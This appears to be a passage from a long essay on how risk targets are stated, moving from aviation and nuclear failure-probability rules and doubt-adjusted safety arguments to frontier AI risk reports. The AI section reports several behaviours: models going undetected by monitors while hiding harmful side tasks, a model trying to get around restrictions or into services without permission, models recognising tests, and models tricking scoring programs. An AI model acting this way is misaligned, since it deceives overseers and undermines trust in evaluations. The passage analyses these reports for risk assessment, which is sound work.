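The best-known target concerns airliners. It limits each catastrophic failure condition, meaning a failure or combination of failures that would kill several people and usually destroy the aircraft, to about one per billion flight hours. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the American aviation regulator, traces this figure to the British officials who certified Concorde. In the 1960s they put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that 10% of those accidents came from the aircraft's systems. Systems should therefore cause less than one severe accident per 10 million hours. Analysing every hazard to check that the total stayed below this limit was impractical, so the officials assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

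(1 in 1,000,000) × 10% ÷ 100 = 1 in 1,000,000,000

The figure of 100 catastrophic failure conditions was assumed for convenience. If a design has 300 and each just meets the target, its systems may cause three times as many accidents as the officials meant to allow. The International Federation of Airworthiness, which explains the target by the same division, reports that European regulators plan to apply the one-in-a-billion target to electric aircraft that take off vertically and carry passengers over cities. These aircraft may have many more or many fewer than 100 ways to fail catastrophically.

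The FAA adopted the British approach in 1982 and now links three grades of harm to a phrase and a number.

| Effect of the failure | Required probability in words | Per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Major: safety margins fall significantly | Remote | About 1 in 100,000 or less |
| Hazardous: a few people may suffer serious or fatal injuries | Extremely remote | About 1 in 10 million or less |
| Catastrophic: several people die | Extremely improbable | About 1 in a billion or less |

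NASA's table for the shuttle also equated "remote" with 1 in 100,000, but NASA used the word to produce an estimate, whereas here the word defines what the manufacturer has to show.

The FAA considers numerical analysis alone generally insufficient to show that a system meets its safety target for catastrophic failures, because the analysis is itself uncertain. If experience indicates that a failure can happen, a calculated probability of one in a billion is not enough to show that the target is met. The agency also doesn't think anyone can yet usefully quantify pilots' errors.

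Two further rules apply whatever the total. First, no single failure may be catastrophic, however improbable it is, and failures count as one unless someone can show that they are independent. Second, if a failure can stay hidden for more than one flight, the chance that it is present must be no more than 1 in 1,000. Once it is present, the chance of whatever would then cause a catastrophe must be no more than about 1 in 100,000 per flight hour. In one of the FAA's examples, a part has a 4 in 1,000 chance of having failed unnoticed, and a second part fails on 1 flight in 4 million. The combined probability is one in a billion, which would meet the target, but the FAA rejects the design because the hidden failure is too likely.

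These rules matter most when the multiplication is wrong, because the crew may then believe it has two layers of protection when it is one failure away from disaster.

The FAA defends the old numbers by pointing to airliners' safety record. That record is good evidence for the rules as a whole, but it cannot show how much the numbers contributed, because manufacturers also had to follow the other rules.

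### Goals for nuclear plants

American nuclear regulators want a plant to add no significant risk to any individual, and to be about as safe for society as other ways of generating electricity, or safer. EPRI, a research institute for the power industry, says that estimating these risks directly is complex and expensive, so analysts usually use two substitutes. According to Kadak's (2008) lecture notes, serious damage to the reactor core should happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years, and a large early release of radioactivity less than once in 100,000.

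The Reactor Safety Study's estimate of 1 in 20,000 would be half the core damage goal, but the study's summary allowed for a fivefold error. A regulator who treated the goal as a strict pass mark would be relying on a margin that the analysis could not establish.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) avoids this by calling the figures goals, not limits, so a calculated risk of 1 in 9,000 would prompt questions without automatically closing a plant. It told its staff to use the goals when writing rules for all plants, not when making specific licensing decisions. The NRC records that in 1996 its advisory committee recommended also using them to derive guidelines for individual plants.

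The NRC also requires defence in depth, a series of measures that prevent an accident or limit the damage if prevention fails. It describes the purpose as accounting for uncertainty with deterministic principles. In practice, a plant needs several barriers, however reliable analysts calculate each one to be. Even if they have underestimated the probability of core damage by a factor of 100, the containment building can still limit the release of radioactive material. The protection is weaker if one earthquake or flood can disable several barriers.

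According to *Safety and Assurance Cases*, a history from the safety consultancy Adelard, the British limit on claims for safety-critical software, one failure in 10,000 demands, was based on what testing could show and made no allowance for doubt about the assumptions. If a plant needs protection that fails no more than once in 10 million demands, separate equipment has to supply the other factor of 1,000, and the designers must show that it does not share the software's weaknesses.

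### Rigour in place of a number

Some standards set a grade of rigour where nobody can demonstrate that a system meets a numerical target. The worse the possible effect of a malfunction, the more thoroughly developers have to check the requirements, the design and the code. DO-178C, the guidelines for aircraft software, has levels from A (the strictest) to E, and the car standard ISO 26262 has levels from D (the strictest) to A. The FAA accepts this approach for complex systems because nobody can test every state they might enter.

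The general standard IEC 61508 sets a range of failure probabilities for each safety integrity level. A level 2 function should fail on between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 demands, and each higher level is ten times stricter. *Confidence* (Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright, 2007) examines how doubt affects such a grade. Suppose an assessor thinks the most likely failure probability is 3 in 1,000, in the middle of level 2. The true value cannot be below zero but could be many times higher, so her mean estimate is above 3 in 1,000. In the paper's model, if she is less than about 67% confident that the system meets level 2, her mean estimate is worse than 1 in 100 and belongs in level 1.

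In one experiment, 12 safety experts judged a system. Three had strong doubts and gave very high failure rates. The other nine were about 90% confident that the system met level 2 or better, yet their average failure probability was 1 in 100, on the boundary with level 1. The experiment was small and covered only one case, but it shows that experts can be highly confident that a system meets a level even when their average failure probability barely meets it.

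Bloomfield and colleagues therefore defend treating a system that looks like level 2 as level 1. Assessors made a similar reduction for the protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant, where doubts about how the software had been developed led to a claim ten times weaker. For a case that relies mainly on having followed a process, Bloomfield and colleagues suggest lowering the level by at least two. British law requires firms to make risks as low as reasonably practicable. Two of the three researchers had earlier helped propose a companion rule, that firms should also be as confident as reasonably practicable. Under that rule, extra analysis could count as a safety improvement even if it found no fault and changed nothing in the system.

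### How doubt changes the total

Reducing a claim by one or two levels is a rough allowance for doubt. Bloomfield's formula for the expected failure probability is more explicit, and it also works with an estimate in place of the worst case:

total risk = P(argument right) × risk if right + P(argument wrong) × risk if wrong

Suppose a developer claims that a system has a one-in-a-million chance of a serious accident each year, and the target is 1 in 100,000. An assessor is 99% confident in the argument and thinks the risk would be 1 in 100 if it were wrong. The total is

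0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000101

or about 1 in 10,000. The claim seemed to beat the target by a factor of ten, but the total misses it by a factor of ten.

| Change | Total risk |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 9,900 |
| Claimed risk ten times lower | 1 in 9,990 |
| Doubt ten times lower | 1 in 91,000 |
| Risk if wrong ten times lower | 1 in 91,000 |

Making the system's calculated failure probability ten times lower hardly changes the total risk. The developer would do better to have someone check the argument independently, or to add a backup that works even if the argument is wrong.

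When assessors cannot estimate the risk if wrong, Bloomfield and colleagues set it to 1. With doubt x and claimed failure probability y, the chance of failure on a randomly chosen demand is at most

x + y − xy

Engineers who need to show a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 often argue for 1 in 10,000 and treat the difference as a margin for doubt. Under the formula, their doubt about the stricter claim can be no more than about 0.0009, so they must be 99.91% confident in it. A requirement of 1 in 100,000 would require more than 99.999% confidence, and Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that experts would express such confidence or be believed if they did.

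The assessor needs much less confidence in the claim if she can limit how wrong it might be. If she can show that the true failure probability is at most 100 times the claimed 1 in 10,000, the worst case is 1 in 100, and about 91% confidence is enough. Bloomfield and colleagues mention such a limit but warn that it is harder to defend.

### Colliders and the end of the world

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, apply the same formula to catastrophes that could happen only once. They consider a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is flawed, the total chance is just over one in a million. That is about 1,000 times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw.

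Assuming that the experiment would destroy the Earth if the safety argument were wrong would be useless here. A 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is wrong would become a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the Earth, and almost any unfamiliar experiment would look intolerable. Ord and colleagues therefore have to estimate the risk if the argument is wrong, an estimate that engineers can sometimes avoid making.

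Ord and colleagues divide possible flaws into three kinds. The theory may be inadequate, as when Lord Kelvin estimated the Earth's age before anyone knew that radioactivity heats rock. The model may leave out something the theory covers. In 1954, the designers of an American nuclear test neglected a reaction in one form of lithium, and the bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Finally, someone may miscalculate. Hospital staff, who have strong reasons to be careful, make errors in about 1 to 2% of drug doses. Ord and colleagues think risk analysts do better, though probably not by many orders of magnitude.

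Their test case is a danger some physicists had suggested, that a particle collider might create a particle of "strange matter" that would convert the whole planet into strange matter. An analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in the United States put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation. The argument had about 30 steps. If each had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the bound the argument was meant to establish.

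A flaw in the analysis came to light after the collider had been running for five years. The analysis relied partly on the fact that natural collisions in space had not destroyed the Earth or the Moon. In 2005, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems. They corrected for this and still put the risk below one in a trillion a year.

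Critics of the Large Hadron Collider in Geneva feared it would create black holes. A 2008 safety study gave three successive arguments against the danger. Black holes would decay at once. If they did not, they would keep their electric charge, and natural collisions would already have revealed the danger. If they neither decayed nor stayed charged, either they would consume the Earth too slowly to matter, or cosmic rays would long ago have produced black holes that destroyed dense stars. Each later argument covers some of the ways the previous one could fail, which reduces the total doubt much more than adding a decimal place to a single calculation would.

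Ord and colleagues praised this study but did not consider it conclusive. Destroying the Earth would kill 6.5 billion people, the population at the time. If society were willing to accept 1,000 expected deaths, the total risk would have to be below about 1 in 6.5 million. With a 1 in 10,000 chance of a flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15%, and they saw no argument for a figure that low. They stress that the numbers are only illustrative.

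*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, who co-wrote the study, spoke in a talk of much lower probabilities, below 1 in 10^40. A decision-maker can learn almost nothing from such a number about the total risk, which includes the chance that the argument behind it is flawed. Even if only one argument in a trillion is flawed, and only one flaw in a trillion leads to disaster, the total is 1 in 10^24, or 10^16 times larger.

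Doubt about an argument could in principle lower the estimate of a risk as well as raise it, but Ord and colleagues argue that when the claimed risk is close to zero, nearly every alternative value is higher. They also consider the objection that their reasoning would forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that this won't end the world. They reply that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel out.

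The weakest part of Ord and colleagues' case is the chance of disaster if a safety argument is flawed. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. Tegmark and Bostrom found a serious error, for example, but the collider still looked safe after it was corrected. Slips of all kinds are common, but few matter, and those that reverse the conclusion are rare. Combining the frequency of all slips with the consequences of the rare ones exaggerates the total risk. Ord and colleagues partly protect themselves against such errors by applying their method to their own paper. Even if there is only a 10% chance that they are right to raise an estimate from one in a billion to one in a million, it should rise to about one in 10 million.

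### Two systems with the same risk

These examples express all the doubt as one probability. Whether that is enough depends on what happens after the first demand. Suppose System A fails at random on 1 demand in 1,000. System B has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a flaw that makes it fail on every demand, and otherwise never fails. Bloomfield and colleagues use almost the same pair as the two extremes of their formula, one with no doubt about a claimed failure rate of 1 in 1,000 and the other with a doubt of 1 in 1,000 about a claim of perfection.

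| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of failing on the first demand | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Chance of failing on the next demand after one success | 0.1% | 0 |
| Chance of failing on the next demand after one failure | 0.1% | 100% |
| Chance of at least one failure in 1,000 demands | 63% | 0.1% |
| Average number of failures in 1,000 demands, if nobody repairs or replaces it | 1 | 1 |

System A's 63% chance of at least one failure in 1,000 demands is 1 − 0.999^1,000. System B's chance stays at 0.1% because either all its demands fail or none do. A single success therefore shows that System B will not fail, while a thousand successes would hardly change anyone's opinion of System A.

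An owner who installs one system for many years should prefer System B, test it once and replace it if it fails the test. If the test is realistic, the average number of failures in service then drops to zero. The same test is almost useless for System A, and the owner needs a second system that fails independently.

The preference can reverse if 1,000 plants install the same design on the same day. With System A, about one plant will fail on its first demand. With System B, there is a 0.1% chance that all 1,000 will fail, assuming that any flaw would be in the design they share. Both systems average one failure, but a country may be able to cope with one accident but not a thousand. A target stated per demand does not distinguish between these cases.

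### One probability, or separate requirements

Those who want to measure epistemic risk with probability can answer that the example only shows the danger of reporting an average. Bloomfield and colleagues describe an assessor's opinion with a full distribution over possible failure probabilities. For System A, all the weight is on a failure probability of 1 in 1,000, while for System B, 99.9% is on zero and 0.1% is on one. The two distributions have the same average, but every row of the table can be calculated from the full distributions. On this view, the regulator should set a target for the quantity that matters, such as the chance of any accident in the plant's lifetime or of many accidents in one year.

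This answer works for the example because the distributions are given. For a real system, the unlikely region where the system is much worse than expected matters most, and it is usually the hardest part of the distribution to justify. A conservative bound needs fewer inputs, but it soon requires more confidence than anyone has, as the 99.91% figure shows.

A target that includes doubt also gives a developer another number to adjust. If an analysis puts the total risk at three times the target, the developer could redesign the system, but it would be easier for an analyst to find a more favourable failure rate for one part, or to raise the confidence in the argument from 99% to 99.7%. This can happen without dishonesty. Ord and colleagues note that modellers who expect a particular answer tend to reach it, and when Congress asked for the shuttle's risk, Silveira gave it a design objective.

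Separate requirements are harder to adjust in this way. An inspector can check whether the failure of one part would bring down an aircraft without knowing how often that part fails. Separate requirements also lead to the right remedy. Even if the calculated risks are equal, a design that relies on one very reliable part needs a backup, while a poorly understood program needs more analysis or a smaller role.

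But a regulator cannot tell from rules of this kind how much they improve safety. A backup adds parts and software, which may introduce new faults, and an extra barrier may cost money that would save more lives elsewhere. To compare these effects, a regulator needs an estimate of risk, even a rough one. Developers can also meet a process requirement with paperwork alone, as happened with the Nimrod safety case.

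The most defensible arrangement is therefore close to the FAA's, with a numerical target for failures whose rates engineers can estimate and further requirements that apply even when the total risk meets the target. The total-risk formula is still useful for checking whether the claimed risk is small compared with the doubt. If it is, further work on the claimed figure is probably wasted.

### Risk as closeness or abnormality

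Some philosophers think probability is the wrong measure of risk even when we know it exactly. In *Risk* (2015), Duncan Pritchard compares two hidden bombs. One will explode if a particular set of numbers comes up in the national lottery, a 1 in 14 million chance. The other will explode only if the weakest horse wins a famous race by a huge margin, a weak football team thrashes the strongest one, and the Queen breaks into Polish during a speech. Pritchard stipulates that the two explosions are equally probable, but he considers the lottery bomb riskier because it would explode if a few balls fell differently, while the world would have to change a great deal to set off the other. In his account, the risk of an event depends on how close the actual situation is to one in which it happens.

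Closeness to disaster explains some safety rules better than the probability of disaster does. An aircraft with a hidden failure is close to disaster because only one more thing has to go wrong. The FAA limits how often aircraft may be in this state, even when the total probability of disaster is acceptable, and it forbids designs that are always one failure away from catastrophe.

Philip Ebert, Martin Smith and Ian Durbach (2020) argue in *Varieties of Risk* that closeness is poorly suited to the role a concept of risk has to play. They propose measuring risk by abnormality instead. An outcome is less risky the more abnormal it would be given the evidence, and it is abnormal if it would call for a special explanation, as the collapse of a recently inspected bridge would but a lottery win would not. By this measure System A is riskier than System B, provided the confidence in B comes from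 a sound argument that it has no flaw. A is expected to fail occasionally, whereas a failure of B would mean that something in the argument was wrong. If the 1 in 1,000 for B came only from drawing units at random from a batch in which some are faulty, a failure of B would need no more explanation than a failure of A.

Neither account easily replaces the number. Closeness depends on facts that the assessor may not know. System B is either very close to failure or nowhere near it, and the regulator has to decide before finding out which. Abnormality avoids this problem because it depends on the evidence, but, like closeness, it does not reflect some important differences in probability. A lottery bomb with a 1 in 100 chance of exploding and one with a 1 in 14 million chance are both only a few balls from exploding, and neither explosion would need special explanation, yet the difference in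 probability would matter to anyone living nearby.

Readers may also judge Pritchard's two bombs differently because they don't believe his stipulation that both are equally likely to go off. The three events in the second case seem far less likely than 1 in 14 million, so some of the intuition may be about probability.

The aviation target raises a further difficulty because regulators need to add risks together. If 100 failure conditions are all equally remote or equally abnormal, the possibility that at least one of them occurs is just as remote or abnormal as any one of them alone. Its probability, however, can be almost 100 times higher, which is why the British officials divided their limit by 100. Ebert and his co-authors explore keeping probability alongside abnormality. A regulator could then use probability to limit the total harm, and use abnormality to identify failures that nobody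 should accept as part of normal operation.

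## How risk is stated for frontier AI systems

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, mostly describe the risk of catastrophe in words, whereas aircraft regulators can compare a failure rate with a numerical limit. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that these developers write safety cases, and treated "safe enough" as equivalent to "does not pose unacceptable risk", though neither phrase sets a numerical limit. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) still described the debate about such safety cases as nascent.

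### Anthropic's ratings

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes a system card with each new model and, less often, a Risk Report on all its models. One danger it rates is misalignment in high-stakes settings, where a model with access to sensitive systems might take harmful actions that nobody intended, hide them, and make a later global catastrophe much more likely.

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) called sabotage risk "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 almost the same rating in February 2026. It then rated the risk from Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, "very low, but higher than for" earlier models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 also rates the risk "very low", though higher than for previous Sonnet models. Anthropic therefore kept the term "very low" even though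 it thought the risk had risen.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, repeats "very low, but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview". It gives these grounds:

- Opus 5 is no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already rated very low.
- In two tests of hiding harmful side tasks from a monitor, it went undetected more often than some recent models, but less often than Mythos Preview.
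- It did better than Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 on most measures of alignment.
- In internal use, monitors caught it trying to get around restrictions, or into a service without permission, in fewer than 0.01% of its responses.
- It showed elevated signs of recognising tests, but Anthropic thinks this is unlikely to have changed the overall conclusion.

Most of these grounds are comparisons. The rating for Opus 5 is based partly on Fable 5, whose rating builds on the one for Mythos Preview, so an error in the Mythos Preview assessment could affect all three. The 0.01% figure is a frequency, but it covers only attempts that the monitors caught, and Anthropic believes the model was trying to finish users' tasks. Estimating the probability of a catastrophe from this frequency requires much more extrapolation than forecasting rare harmful answers from a sample of similar queries.

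Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published two months later, summarises the risk as "low" and refers readers to the August Risk Report for the reasons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 briefly explains that the change from "very low" reflects "increased uncertainty" after Anthropic disclosed incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations.

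### What the change of word tells a reader

Anthropic's tests suggest that Opus 5.5 behaves better than Opus 5. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports the best scores of any model so far on Anthropic's automated audit, which covers thousands of simulated situations. A reader comparing the two Opus cards could conclude the reverse because Anthropic had become less confident in its assessment, just as the reactor assessor did when a colleague pointed out the wrong catalyst.

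The total-risk formula shows how this can raise a rating. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 100,000 if the safety argument is right and 1 in 100 if it is wrong. With 1% doubt about the argument, the total risk is about 1 in 9,100. With 5% doubt, it is about 1 in 2,000, even though no test result has changed. These figures are invented. Anthropic's change of word could reflect a rise of 20% or 400%.

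The incidents may also have made good audit scores less reassuring, since a good score is weaker evidence of safety if models that do well in simulated situations still cause incidents. Anthropic has since added situations modelled on real incidents to its tests, which should help, at least against incidents of the same kind.

Readers can therefore tell from the change of word that Anthropic is more worried, but not how much more, and they can't compare its "low" with another company's. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), published on 14 August, made the change a main point. Seven weeks earlier, Anthropic (2026) had corrected the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card because its summary had "low" where the detailed section had "very low". Someone can mistype a probability too, but readers could check it against the calculation behind it.

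### The argument behind "low"

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August supports its misalignment rating with eight main claims, most of which contain verbal probabilities. One is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment", roughly a serious fault that affects a model's behaviour everywhere and that nobody has found, is "very unlikely". Four lines of evidence support this claim:

| Evidence | How probable it makes the hidden fault |
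|---|---|
| Experience with earlier models | Unlikely |
| Experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour | Somewhat unlikely |
| The way Anthropic trained the current models | Somewhat unlikely |
| Tests of the current models' alignment | Unlikely |

Whether these add up to "very unlikely" depends on how much they overlap. Suppose a reader takes "unlikely" as 15% and "somewhat unlikely" as 30%. If the four lines of evidence are independent, Bloomfield and Rushby's rule for diverse subclaims multiplies the doubts:

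0.15 × 0.30 × 0.30 × 0.15 = 0.002

The chance of a hidden fault is then 0.2%, but it is 15% if the weaker lines of evidence add nothing to the strongest. Overlap is quite possible, because a model that can hide its aims from tests could mislead both the people who assess it and those who learned from its predecessors.

Another claim is that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe from such a fault. If "somewhat likely" means 60%, the chance that a fault exists and the safeguards would fail is between 0.08% and 6%. Some readers might call both ends of that range "low", but a government would probably treat them very differently.

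The report also claims that "threat modeling is sufficient", which serves the same purpose as the side-claim that the hazard list is complete. It then lists limitations, such as that models might be better at covert action than Anthropic believes, or that their abilities might change suddenly with scale. These are useful defeaters because an outside reviewer can ask what evidence would show that each has come true.

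### Tests that no longer settle the question

Anthropic also rates the risk that AI systems will dramatically accelerate research in fields such as weapons or AI itself. It used to give models a set of research tasks and could rule out dangerous ability if they failed. Opus 5 beat the best human results on all but two of the tasks, so Anthropic no longer relies on this test.

Anthropic's judgement now rests mainly on the experience of its staff, who used Opus 5 in their daily work and found that it was not close to replacing them, especially the more senior researchers. Internal measures, which Anthropic publishes only in part, also showed no sustained doubling of the pace of progress. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, objects that Anthropic is "going on vibes". Staff who work with a model every day may well notice weaknesses that a benchmark misses, but outsiders cannot check their impressions.

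One published measure, an index that combines many benchmarks, does have an uncertainty interval. Opus 5 scored 162.1 on it, with a 95% interval from 158.0 to 167.3. Anthropic calculated the interval by repeating the analysis 100 times, each time leaving out a random fifth of the benchmarks. The interval therefore shows how much the score depends on the choice of benchmarks, but not whether any of them measures the ability to do research, which is the larger uncertainty.

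Outside reviewers can examine some of the unpublished evidence. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had access to non-public material when it reviewed Anthropic's February report. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that the report did not adequately support its rating of the risk as "very low". METR was judging the argument, so the risk may still have been very low. In the September card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic writes that it "continue[s]" to rate this risk low, and that METR's tests of the new model were consistent with its assessment. A reader with only these two documents cannot tell whether the risk rose in between.

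### Three protein-design runs

A developer may set benchmark scores aside when judging risk, as Anthropic did for biological weapons. A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons if it can replace the few experts whose skills are now the main obstacle to making such weapons. Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 on automated biology tests, and slightly better on some, but Anthropic concluded that Opus 5 was the weaker model and did not cross the threshold.

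Part of the reason was a small experiment. Each model had 24 hours and $10,000 to plan a project and design 30 proteins that would bind one muscle protein but not a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs. An early version of Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs on its first attempt and none on its second, because it kept checking its own work.

This task deserves some weight because it is closer to the threshold than a set of short questions. But two failures are weak evidence of how often Opus 5 would fail. A model that completed such projects three quarters of the time would fail both attempts about one time in 16. Anthropic admits that it has not run the experiment at scale. It also used no expert testers or trials with human participants for Opus 5, because it judged that the model did not advance the frontier.

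For weapons that already exist, Anthropic assumes that Opus 5 could help and relies on safeguards, including classifiers that block dangerous answers. It calls the remaining risk "low but still not negligible". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, Anthropic revised its rating of this risk after finding the gap.

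The gap shows that a rating can be wrong for a reason unrelated to the model or the quality of the classifiers. Anthropic could have detected this error by sending a harmless test message through every route to the model and checking that the classifier responded. The gap does not imply that anyone got help with a weapon, because contractors are a much smaller and better-known group than the public.

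### When cheating changes the score

METR often summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, about 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model cheated.

An invented example shows why the scoring matters so much. A model attempts ten long tasks, solves three, fails three, and tricks the scoring program on the other four instead of doing the work.

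| Treatment of the four cheating runs | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 3 of 10, or 30% |
| Leave them out | 3 of 6, or 50% |
| Count them as successes | 7 of 10, or 70% |

The time horizon is the task length at which success falls to 50%, so tasks of this length are beyond it, exactly at it or well within it, depending on the treatment. More runs would make each percentage more precise but would not show which treatment is right.

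How best to count cheating depends on what the reader wants to know. Counting it as failure suits a reader who plans to give the model work it must do without cheating, but not one who worries about its hidden abilities, because a model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly. METR's highest figure is about 24 times its lowest, and a reader who sees only one of them will not know that it depends on how cheating was counted.

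All three figures measure capability, not risk, which also depends on what a model can access. A model that can do a week's work could be quite safe without dangerous access, while a less capable one could do great harm if it controls a power grid. The cheating may be more relevant to safety than the hours, since it shows the model sometimes pursues a score in ways its developers did not intend.

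### OpenAI and evidence before training

A developer also has to decide whether to train the next model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) extends safety cases to this earlier stage. Evidence is harder to get at this point because the system does not yet exist.

OpenAI faced such a decision that summer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success. It wanted to do smaller runs first and "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding". This resembles introducing a new machine on a small scale before using it widely. Starting small works only if small runs resemble large ones, and Anthropic's list of limitations includes the possibility that they don't.

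OpenAI has also promised to slow or stop development when proceeding would pose "an unacceptable safety risk", but it does not give a probability at which a risk becomes unacceptable. Nor does it specify how much evidence counts as "more evidence". Both commitments leave room for judgement, which may be necessary with a new technology, but an outsider would find it hard to show that OpenAI had broken either.

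### What the European Union accepts

The EU's AI Act sets rules for general-purpose models, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to follow them. The Code is voluntary, though CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks it may influence what other governments expect. The Code applies to "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model.

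Developers who sign the EU's Code of Practice must estimate both the probability and the severity of harm. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* calls the Code's rules on modelling and estimating risk a major advance over current practice, but the estimate may be quantitative, semi-quantitative or qualitative. The Code's examples are a score such as "moderate" or "critical", a matrix entry such as "unlikely" with "high" impact, and a range of percentages with a range of damage in euros.

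A developer can therefore comply without stating a number. The matrix at least requires separate ratings for probability and severity, whereas a single word like "low" combines them. But Cox's objections to risk matrices apply here too, and two companies can use "unlikely" for very different probabilities.

The Code's rules for accepting a risk are more demanding in that they require developers to consider epistemic risk. Developers define tiers of risk in advance, mainly by what a model can do, and leave a safety margin for uncertainty. The margin has to allow for problems such as tests that failed to bring out a model's full abilities and safeguards that work less well than expected. Developers decide how large the margin should be.

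### From a benchmark score to expected damage

Some researchers have tried to express risk in numbers rather than words. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, note that a model's capabilities are only indicators of risk. In a pilot study, they showed experts results from Cybench, a set of hacking exercises from professional competitions, and asked them to estimate the probability that a model with those results would help real attackers succeed.

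SaferAI, a French non-profit organisation that several of these researchers belong to, then built a larger version. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) presents models of nine kinds of attack. Each divides an attack into steps and combines four quantities:

expected damage per year = attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

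Human experts in a Delphi study, and language models acting as experts, estimate how an AI system with a given benchmark score would change these quantities. Each estimate is a range, so a computer draws a random value from each, multiplies the values and repeats this many times. This produces distributions of possible damage with and without help from AI.

The following invented figures show what happens to the uncertainty.

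| Quantity | Middle estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 50 to 200 |
| Attacks per attacker each year | 10 | 5 to 20 |
| Chance that an attack succeeds | 2% | 0.5% to 8% |
| Damage per successful attack | $1 million | $100,000 to $10 million |

Multiplying the middle estimates gives $20 million a year. If the four errors are independent and each quantity is spread evenly around its middle estimate on a logarithmic scale, the 90% range for the total runs from about $1.1 million to $350 million. A few very bad outcomes pull the average up to about $91 million, so reporting only the $20 million figure would understate the expected damage by more than a factor of four.

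The errors may not be independent. An expert who underestimates criminals' skill may set both the number of attacks and their success rate too low. If all four quantities are at the top of their ranges, the damage is $3.2 billion.

The model is more informative about the difference AI makes than about total damage. If AI increases the number of attackers by 20% and their chance of success by half, without changing the damage per successful attack, expected damage rises by a factor of 1.8. The large uncertainty about damage per attack cancels out of this factor. If the increase in attackers could be anything from 0% to 44%, and the increase in their chance of success anything from 0% to 125%, the factor has a 90% range of only about 1.2 to 2.8. A company could use this to decide which safeguard to improve first, even with little idea of the total damage.

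The step from benchmark results to real attacks is the hardest to justify. In ExploitBench, a test in the Opus 5 card, models try to exploit 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The test divides each exploit into 16 stages.

| Model | Average stages reached, with prompts to keep trying | Complete exploits in all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 5.56 | 2 |
| Opus 5 | 10.14 | 99 |
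| Mythos 5 | 10.80 | 132 |

From Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, the average number of stages almost doubled, while the number of complete exploits rose about fiftyfold. An expert's estimate of the extra risk may be very different depending on which of these results they see. Benchmarks also become less informative as models improve. Anthropic dropped another cyber test, CyberGym, because the best models score close to the maximum. A risk model based on such a test would produce the same estimate for every later AI model.

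SaferAI estimates damage, whereas Barrett and colleagues estimate how likely an argument is to be true, as in their 22% confidence in a seven-day response. A developer could use both, since a damage estimate that assumes a quick response is only as reliable as that assumption. Both use language models in place of experts, so both are open to the objection that copies of one model may share the same errors.

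### Probabilistic risk assessment without component records

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) aim to cover many more dangers by adapting the method that engineers use for nuclear plants. Assessors go through a list of a model's aspects, such as its abilities, knowledge and access to tools, and ask how each could lead to harm. They trace the possible paths from the model to society, both forwards from the model and backwards from the harm. For each path they choose a likelihood band and a severity band, and record their evidence and assumptions. A software tool combines the results into a report card.

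The inputs to a risk estimate for an AI model are much weaker than those for a nuclear plant. Rasmussen's team had some records of how often pumps and valves failed. An AI model has no parts with known failure rates, and its behaviour may change with the next version. Likelihood and severity bands make this weakness visible, but they are wide. If each band covers a factor of ten, two dangers with the same pair of bands can differ in expected harm by a factor of 100.

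As with the Reactor Safety Study, the list of paths may be more useful than the total, although the assessors can list only the paths they think of.

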